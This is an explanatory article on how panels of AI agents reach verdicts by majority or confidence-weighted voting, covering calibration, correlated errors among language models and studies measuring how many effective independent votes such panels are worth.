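# Majority voting and stated confidence among AI agents: when confident errors win and how they are found

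## How do several AI agents arrive at one verdict?

AI agents can reach one verdict by voting. A system puts the same question to several language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), or to one model many times, and combines the replies into a single answer. Developers do this because a single model sometimes gives a fluent but wrong answer, and they hope that different replies will contain different errors. The vote may count every reply equally or give more weight to replies with higher stated confidence. These two methods can produce opposite answers from the same replies, and weighting can favor the wrong answer when the most confident replies are wrong.

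An *agent* is a language model that receives a task, sometimes with a memory and tools such as a search engine, and returns an answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, requiring planning, tool use and a memory that lasts from one exchange to the next. Under that definition, a model that only answers a quiz question is not an agent, although its answer can still be counted as a vote. The *panel* is the group of agents whose answers a system combines, and the *verdict* is the single answer that results. *Stated confidence* is the number or phrase an agent uses to report how sure it is of its answer, such as 0.8 or "fairly confident".

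A panel of "agents" can be either one model sampled repeatedly, which is cheaper, or several different models, usually from different companies. A language model chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so forty runs of one model on the same arithmetic problem give forty somewhat different chains of reasoning and perhaps five different final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called the repeated-sampling approach a "self-ensemble". Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFugue*, a system of research agents that search the web in parallel, use the terms homogeneous and heterogeneous teams.

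Some panels look more varied than they are. Kaesberg and colleagues gave each panel three expert personas suited to the task, but used the same Llama 3 model for all three. A persona changes the model's instructions but not its knowledge. If the model has learned a false date, three personas or forty samples may all repeat it, and a vote will count the repetition as agreement.

One use for such votes is settling prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens and somebody has to declare whether it did. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested a panel of three models on 1,189 past questions from the exchange Kalshi. Each model received the same packet of up to ten web sources and returned YES or NO, a confidence between 0 and 1, and written reasons. Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B.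 The third came from OpenAI and is listed as GPT-5 Nano in the thesis's methods but as GPT-4o in its result tables.

Fact-checking panels use almost the same form. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent reads a claim and returns true or false, a confidence score with at most two decimals, and a justification of under 100 words. Panels also grade the work of other models. Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a scheme in which models vote on generated answers, or average their scores when the task calls for a number. In a compliance check, agents similarly read a rule and a document, then vote on whether the document breaks the rule.

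### Rules that count heads

Most voting rules share one formula. Write $a_i$ for the answer of agent $i$ and $w_i$ for the weight of its vote. Each candidate answer collects the weights of the agents that gave it, and the largest total wins:

$$\text{verdict} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ equals 1 if agent $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The rules differ in their choice of $w_i$.

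A *majority vote* sets every weight to 1. With two options, the winner has more than half the votes. With more options, the most frequent answer wins even if it has less than half, which is called a plurality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that a model that is right on only 30% of its samples can therefore still win the vote, provided its wrong answers differ from one another. For example, three samples out of ten might agree on the right answer while the other seven each give a different wrong one. On a yes/no question, all the wrong samples give the same answer, so a right answer with 30% of the votes loses. Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) restates for language models, gives the conditions under which a larger panel is more likely to be right.

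Under a *threshold rule*, an answer must win a set share of the agents, not just more than any other answer. Kaesberg and colleagues tested thresholds of more than 50% of the agents, more than 66% (a supermajority) and all of them (*unanimity*). A vote under such a rule can end without a verdict. The agents may then talk for another round, or the system may pass the question to a human or a stronger check, which is called *escalation*.

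The same experiments also tested ballots that let an agent do more than name one answer. In ranked voting, the agent orders all the candidate answers; in cumulative voting, it divides up to 25 points among them; in approval voting, it endorses as many as it likes. With Llama 3 8B, 59% of discussions under approval voting ended with no agreed answer, because the agents often approved every candidate.

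Ties also need a rule, and designers choose different ones. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks them at random. Kaesberg and colleagues sent the agents back for more discussion. Kota resolved ties to NO. With three agents and two options, a tie can only happen when one agent fails to reply and the other two disagree, so under Kota's rule the contract always resolves to NO when that happens.

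### Rules that weigh confidence

A *confidence-weighted vote* sets $w_i = c_i$, the confidence that agent $i$ states. The prompts in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) tell each agent to give a number between 0.0 and 1.0 after its answer. A system can also use phrases by assigning each one a value. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), "very confident" has a weight of 3, "moderately confident" 2 and "uncertain" 1, and a second version uses a score from 0 to 10.

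The *highest-confidence rule* adopts the answer of whichever agent reports the most confidence, without adding anything up across agents. The other agents' answers have no effect on the verdict because they reported less confidence. Hu and colleagues used this rule for the main results of their web-search teams.

The appeal of weighting is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its samples on a yes/no question, and the samples err independently. Plain counting needs about forty samples to reach 90% accuracy. If right answers carried twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than ten would do, as *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out. That work also supplies a dial between counting and deference to the most confident sample. Each weight becomes

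$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is another "temperature", unrelated to the sampling setting. As $T$ grows the weights even out and the rule turns back into a majority vote. As $T$ shrinks towards zero, only the highest confidence counts.

*Log-odds weights* come from statistical theory. An agent with probability $p$ of being right gets the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

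On a two-option question, an agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so its vote counts against the answer it gives. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to $K$ options. The weight becomes $\ln\left((K-1)\,p_i/(1-p_i)\right)$, which is zero when an agent is as accurate as a random guess (25% for four options). They prove that no other rule has a higher expected accuracy if the agents err independently given the true answer. If all agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the best rule is a plain majority vote.

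In that proof, $p_i$ is the agent's known accuracy over many questions. Using the agent's stated confidence instead is a shortcut, and the guarantee still holds only if the stated figures are as good as measured ones. A system that uses this shortcut also needs a cap on the weights, because an agent that states a confidence of 1.0 gets an infinite weight and outvotes any number of other agents.

Measuring an agent's accuracy requires knowing the right answers to many past questions. *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by having a committee of model graders score each agent's past answers from −100 to 100, with an uncertainty for each score. Another model then writes the final answer using this record. The procedure does not use stated confidence, but the record is only as good as the graders, and the final step depends on a model's judgement, whereas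 the other rules calculate a sum.

The remaining option is to keep stated confidence and correct it. Language models tend to report high numbers whatever the question, so raw weights bunch together near the top. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, a system in which three models discuss a question and then vote, replaced each stated figure with a value from a short scale:

| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
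|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 up to but excluding 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 up to but excluding 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

### Five agents, two answers

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers. Three choose A, each with a stated confidence of 0.60, and two choose B, each at 0.95.

| Rule | Support for A | Support for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
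| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | A |
| Supermajority (over 66%) | 60% | 40% | none |
| Unanimity | 60% | 40% | none |
| Highest-confidence rule | 0.60 | 0.95 | B |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 1.80 | 1.90 | B |
| Log-odds weights from stated confidence | 1.22 | 5.89 | B |
| Rescaled weights of Chen and colleagues | 0.30 | 1.60 | B |
| Log-odds weights, every agent known to be 70% accurate | 2.54 | 1.69 | A |

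Every rule that uses the stated numbers overturns the majority here, though by very different margins. Summed confidence gives B a lead of about 5%, and B would have lost if its two agents had said 0.89. Log-odds weights give B a much larger lead, because adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. Three agents at 0.60 give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1 for A, while two at 0.95 give 19 × 19, or 361 to 1 for B. The combined odds are about 107 to 1 for B. Under this rule, a single agent at 0.95 outweighs seven at 0.60, and the two B agents would still have won at 0.65 each.

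Rescaling the weights is meant to deal with overconfidence, but in this example it increases the confident agents' advantage. A B agent has about 1.6 times the weight of an A agent before rescaling and 8 times afterwards. The scale spreads out numbers that bunch near the top, which helps if an agent that states 0.95 really is right more often than one that states 0.60. It offers no protection against an agent that states 0.95 and is wrong. The weights also change abruptly between steps. If the A agents had stated 0.61, each would have had three times as much weight, though B would still have won.

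Small choices of format can also decide the verdict. At temperature $T = 1$ the verdict is A, by 5.47 to 5.17 before normalising, and at $T = 0.5$ it is B. If the agents stated their confidence in phrases, and the three said "moderately confident" while the two said "very confident", the 3-2-1 weights would produce a tie at six points each.

The table can't show which answer is right. If agents that state 0.95 confidence are right 95% of the time, and the five agents err independently, B is much more likely to be correct. If the two agents that chose B state 0.95 for every answer, their confidence carries no information and the vote count is the better guide.

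### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be informative in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

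$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) computes AUROC this way, by comparing every right answer with every wrong one. A tie conventionally counts as half a win.

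Suppose three panels answer the same ten questions, and each gets the first six right and the last four wrong. They differ only in the confidence they report.

| Question | Correct? | Flat panel | Inflated panel | Graded panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
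| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The flat panel is perfectly calibrated, since it states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the textbook case of calibration without discrimination. The inflated panel is poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.60, yet anyone who noticed the pattern in its confidence could separate every right answer from every wrong one. The graded panel is well calibrated and sorts its answers moderately well. Across the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong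 answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 12, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2.

A confidence-weighted vote first needs confidence that discriminates between right and wrong answers. If every agent on a panel states the same figure, whether 0.60 or 0.99, the result is the same as a majority vote. Even when the right agents are more confident, the wrong answer can win if the rule gives too little weight to the difference. Suppose two agents are right and say 0.95, while three are wrong and say 0.85, as on the inflated panel. Summed confidence gives the wrong answer 2.55 and the right one 1.90. The right answer wins under the highest-confidence rule, under log-odds weights (5.89 against 5.20) and, narrowly, under the rescaled weights (1.6 against 1.5), because these rules amplify small differences in confidence. If the agents at 0.95 were wrong and those at 0.85 were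 right, the same three rules would choose the wrong answer.

Researchers usually compute AUROC over many questions at once, so a panel can score well because its agents all report less confidence on hard questions and more on easy ones. This pattern helps in deciding which verdicts to trust, but it doesn't help settle a vote when agents disagree about a single question, because it doesn't show which of them is more likely to be right.

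### What "confidence" can refer to

Stated confidence is text that the model writes like the rest of its reply, and a figure such as "0.9" need not reflect the process that produced the answer. Two other signals are also often called "confidence".

*Token probability* comes from the model's internal calculations. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the answer a score. Long answers score low simply because of their length, so researchers often use a kind of average per token. The result measures how likely the model was to write those words, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cautions that it need not be the probability that the answer is correct. The paper's comparison also measures the token score in several contexts,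 such as after the word "Guess:", because the same answer can score differently depending on the preceding text.

*Agreement among samples* is the share of matching replies when a model answers the same question several times, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. Its precision depends on the number of samples, and ten samples can only give steps of a tenth. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC over calibration measures partly because agreement is coarse and stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. AUROC can still measure how well each one ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In the five-agent example, agreement on A is 60%. The agents behind A also state 0.60, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

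*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples, using small Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions with all the signals present, stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the *resolution* (0.064 against 0.032), so calibration error alone doesn't show which signal is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall average; the flat panel above would score 0 and the graded panel 0.04.

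Stated confidence had a low calibration error after recalibration because it stayed close to the base rate. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task their recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.50. Before recalibration, stated confidence was nearly unrelated to the other signals, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.086, where 1 would mean the same ordering. These models are very small by the standards of late 2026, and the exact figures may not carry over to large ones. In large models too, however, a low calibration error can come from a signal that hardly distinguishes one answer from another.

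### Where the methods came from

The first experiments used models that are now several generations old, but later systems still copy their designs. In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, in which they sampled forty chains of reasoning from one model and took the most frequent final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also tried weighting each sample by its probability, averaged per token, and got 74.1%. The weights made little difference because the model assigned nearly the same probability to correct and incorrect chains.

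Multi-agent debate followed in 2023, when Du, Li and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked it to revise its own (*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*). This is a form of *deliberation*, in which agents see one another's answers or arguments before the final vote. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic reached 81.8%, against 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 85.0%, but the error margins were nearly four points on either side, so that gain could be luck.

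ReConcile, which Chen and colleagues released later that year, combined discussion with confidence-weighted voting. Three different models (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2) exchanged answers, explanations and confidence figures for up to three rounds before the vote. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, an unweighted vote scored 76%, a vote weighted by raw confidence 78%, and one weighted by rescaled confidence 79%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 83%, 84% and 85%. In a separate comparison on StrategyQA, choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence scored lowest, at 74.7%, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote.

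The order favours confidence weighting, but the evidence is thin. Most of the experiments used 100 questions per task, so a one-point lead is a difference of one question. Chen and colleagues also chose their scale after comparing five candidates on these same two tasks, which biases the comparison slightly towards that scale.

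## When does a majority of agents get closer to the truth?

A majority vote among agents is more likely to be right than its individual members when each agent is right more than half the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Current language models are often accurate enough, but their mistakes are rarely unrelated. One panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Independent agents

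The Marquis de Condorcet published the underlying theorem in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number $n$ of agents. Each agent is right with probability $p$, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out the three cases. If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises with the size of the panel and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ falls towards 0. If $p$ is exactly one half, $P_n$ stays at one half.

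Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time. Exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, exactly four 36.0%, and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Accuracy of each agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 9 agents | 15 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
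| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% | 15.4% |

In the bottom row, where each agent is right 40% of the time, the majority is right less often than a single agent, and every agent added makes the group less accurate.

To see why one half is the turning point, add two agents to a panel. They can only change the verdict if the existing vote was won by a single vote and both newcomers go against it. The net effect on accuracy is

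$$P_{n+2}-P_n = \binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

Adding two agents to a majority vote of independent, equally accurate agents makes the majority more accurate only if each agent is right more than half the time. For three agents that are each right 70% of the time, adding two more raises the majority's accuracy by 3 × 0.0441 × 0.4, or 5.3 percentage points. The last factor is twice an agent's accuracy minus one. It is the only factor that can be negative, which happens when accuracy is below one half.

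The agents don't have to be equally accurate. Grofman and colleagues report that for very large panels, an average accuracy above one half is enough. In a small panel, though, a unanimous vote can be less reliable than a split one. In one of their examples, two voters are right 80% of the time and a third is always wrong, for an average accuracy of 53%. A two-to-one majority on this panel is right two times out of three, while a unanimous vote is always wrong.

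### Weights for agents of unequal accuracy

Log-odds weights are the best choice when the agents err independently and the designer knows how accurate each one is. If both answers are equally likely before anyone votes, the answer with the larger total weight is more probable, and no rule can do better than picking the more probable answer.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, are the usual reference for this result. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush and to earlier work by Shapley. Shapley and Grofman also work through a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best member alone is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weak members can outvote the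 two strong ones. Log-odds weights (2.20 for a strong member, 0.41 for a weak one) raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the weak members decides when they don't.

The best weighting sometimes lets one agent decide every vote. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) gives an example with five agents whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The most accurate agent has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 2.06, so they can never outvote it. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple majority.

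An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, so a designer could measure that accuracy once and use the same weight on any panel. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate accuracy from the votes alone, which they compare to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. It works because independent voters that agree with the majority more often are also more accurate. But if most voters make the same mistake, they form the majority and look accurate.

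### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Dependence between agents has a convenient measure. Score each agent 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that score, and let $\varphi$ be the correlation between two agents' scores. The average score of $k$ agents has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\varphi\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the *effective number of votes*:

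$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

The correction comes from survey statistics, where people from the same cluster tend to give similar answers. With $k=9$ and $\varphi=0.391$, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.13, so the nine agents count as 2.18 independent votes. Extra agents soon stop helping, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\varphi$, which is about 2.6 here.

Some panels are worth even less. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), models from the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families gave trading calls on the same securities on the same days. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models together were worth only 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as any one of the models would have been alone. A majority of three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

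*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations, given a correlation of about 0.52 between their votes. That estimate is probably too low. The paper compares how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages with how much it would vary if every vote were independent and had the same probability of being "yes". The measured correlation therefore rises when all five models correctly vote "yes" on a cryptographic package, even though they have made no shared mistake.

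The effective number also doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. If two of them often fail together but all three never do, the majority's accuracy can be as low as 60%. With the same pairwise correlation, if either all three fail together or at most one fails, it can reach 87%, above the 78.4% for independent agents. Pairwise correlation is a good warning sign, but finding out how accurate a panel's majority is requires checking its verdicts against known answers.

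### A shared cause of error

A simple model explains why panels hit a ceiling. Suppose that on a fraction $\pi$ of questions some common misconception is at work, such as an error repeated across the training data. On those questions each agent is right with probability $r$, which is below one half. On the rest, each is right with probability $q$, which is above one half. Given the type of question, the agents err independently. The accuracy of the majority is then

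$$A_n = (1-\pi)\,P_n(q) + \pi\,P_n(r)$$

As the panel grows, $P_n(q)$ goes to 1 and $P_n(r)$ goes to 0, so accuracy approaches $1-\pi$.

Suppose the misconception affects 20% of questions and always produces the wrong answer, while on the other 80% each agent is right 87.5% of the time. A single agent is right on 70% of all questions, the same as in Condorcet's example above. Five agents now reach 78.7% instead of 83.7%, nine reach 79.8%, and no panel gets past 80%.

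If the misconception is weaker, adding agents can lower accuracy. If each agent is right 40% of the time on the affected questions and 90% on the others, one agent scores 80%, five score 85.7%, and twenty-five score 83.1%. The larger panel scores lower than the panel of five because its majority is less often right by chance on the affected questions. An infinitely large panel would score 80%, the same as a single agent.

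Repeated samples of one model fit this description closely, because under fixed settings they are independent draws once the question is given. Whether their majority is likely to be right depends on whether the model gets that particular question right more than half the time, which its average over a benchmark doesn't show. If a model is right on 90% of its samples for three quarters of the questions and on 10% for the rest, its average is 70% and the majority of a thousand samples is right on 75% of questions. Independence is therefore easy to defend one question at a time, but the agents then have to be right more than half the time on every question, which nobody can guarantee.

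### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) contains the most thorough measurement of a real panel. The panel had nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models have since replaced most of these. Each model read a premise and a hypothesis and answered whether the premise implied the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct.

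On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the judges were individually right 64% to 72% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives the 2.18 effective votes computed above. The majority was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli simulated independent votes using each judge's own pattern of mistakes on easy, medium and hard items, and the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. Grouping items by difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, and ten finer groups explained 13.5%.

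The effect of correlated errors is clearest when the judges are unanimous. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number in the simulation was less than one.

Ambiguous questions explain part of this. Of those 51 items, 36 were in the third of the data where the human annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. But ambiguity can't explain all of it, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

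Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI has the same format as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two chatbot replies, where each item has a fixed correct answer.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
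| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on every other dataset. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because the best judge can be identified only once the correct answers are known.

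The last three rows show more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. Weighting judges by accuracy made almost no difference, which isn't surprising when they are so similar in accuracy. Under the three-option log-odds formula, the best judge on MNLI would get only about a quarter more weight than the worst. Dawid-Skene, a standard method, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, without known answers. It did worse than plain counting on MNLI, as one would expect if it treats shared mistakes as a sign of accuracy. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to independence, and Kohli puts the limit for the stable methods at 11%. Weights based on the error correlations closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, so they are hard to rely on.

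Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't have helped much either, because five judges already supplied 90% of the panel's effective votes. On MNLI, removing a single judge raised accuracy in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

Shapley and Grofman suggested in 1984 that dependent voters be sorted into blocs, with one verdict taken per bloc and the blocs weighted as if they were individuals. Kohli's correlations between language models hardly follow the companies that built them, which would be the obvious blocs. The correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.435 between the two Meta models, while the average between families was 0.389. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge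 from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HuggingFace, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%.

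Comparing models with random choice can exaggerate how alike their errors are, because many exam questions have one tempting wrong option that people would also pick. Such options don't as easily explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, with no publicly stated link between them.

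Replacing weak agents with strong ones reduces a panel's mistakes, but the whole panel is more likely to share the mistakes that remain, and voting can't remove a mistake that every agent makes.

Kohli's correlation measures whether two agents fail on the same questions, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two agents that both fail give the same wrong answer. That rate is always 100% on yes/no questions, but it can be close to zero when there are many possible answers, and then a panel with strongly correlated failures may still vote correctly.

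### Why consensus worked on mathematics

That distinction largely explains the most favorable recent result. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Qwen3-235B and three models from other companies (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) also each solved the problem once, without seeing the others' work. The three models other than Qwen3-235B then served as voters. The system picked the candidate whose final answer matched the most voters' answers, and used the candidate pool to break ties.

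On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the panel picked a correct answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a majority vote among the twelve candidates. Four verifiers, models trained to score solutions, reached between 92.8% and 95.6%. The panel's lead over three of them was statistically significant, but its one-point lead over the best, AceMath-72B, was not ($p=0.142$). On OlympiadBench, which is harder, the panel reached 72.6% and the majority vote 65.4%.

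Lower error correlation is not the reason. In Liu's measurements, the average error correlation was 0.68 among four samples of one model, 0.52 among models from one family, and 0.47 among models from different families, which is still higher than Kohli's 0.391. By the formula above, Liu's four models were worth 1.66 votes, and Kohli's nine were worth more.

What differs is where the wrong answers go. Liu's own formula for unanimous errors makes this concrete. It gives the probability that all $M$ agents agree on the same wrong answer, when their average accuracy is $a$, their error correlation is $\rho$, and an agent that errs falls for the most popular wrong answer with probability $s$:

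$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)c+j}{c+j}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the chance that every agent errs, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. Four agents with an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.47 all err on 11.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% if they were independent. On yes/no questions $s$ is 1, so all of those errors are unanimous. If $s$ is 0.5, the agents agree on a wrong answer on only 0.7% of questions, and their wrong answers are split on the rest of the 11.4%.

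Unanimous agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of a correct answer on some tasks than on others. In the table, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test with up to ten options per question.

| Panel and task | Questions with a unanimous verdict | Unanimous verdicts that were right | Questions with a unanimous wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
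| Liu, OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| Liu, GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| Liu, MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |
| Kohli, MNLI | 31.9% | 90.9% | 2.9% |

Liu describes shared errors as near zero on competition mathematics and a real limit on science questions. The table only partly supports this, since OlympiadBench is mathematics and had more unanimous errors than GPQA. Liu also examined each of the six GPQA cases. Two were correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected because of their wording. The other four came from habits the models shared. In one, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram.

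The candidate pool also affects accuracy, because the system can only return one of twelve existing solutions. An answer the panel favors can't win if no candidate contains it. On MATH-500, at least one candidate was correct 98.6% of the time, so this restriction mostly filtered out bad answers. When the panel answered directly, without the pool, it got 95.6%, the same as AceMath-72B. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the pool held the panel back, because only 56.7% of problems had a correct candidate, while the panel got 70.0% when it answered directly.

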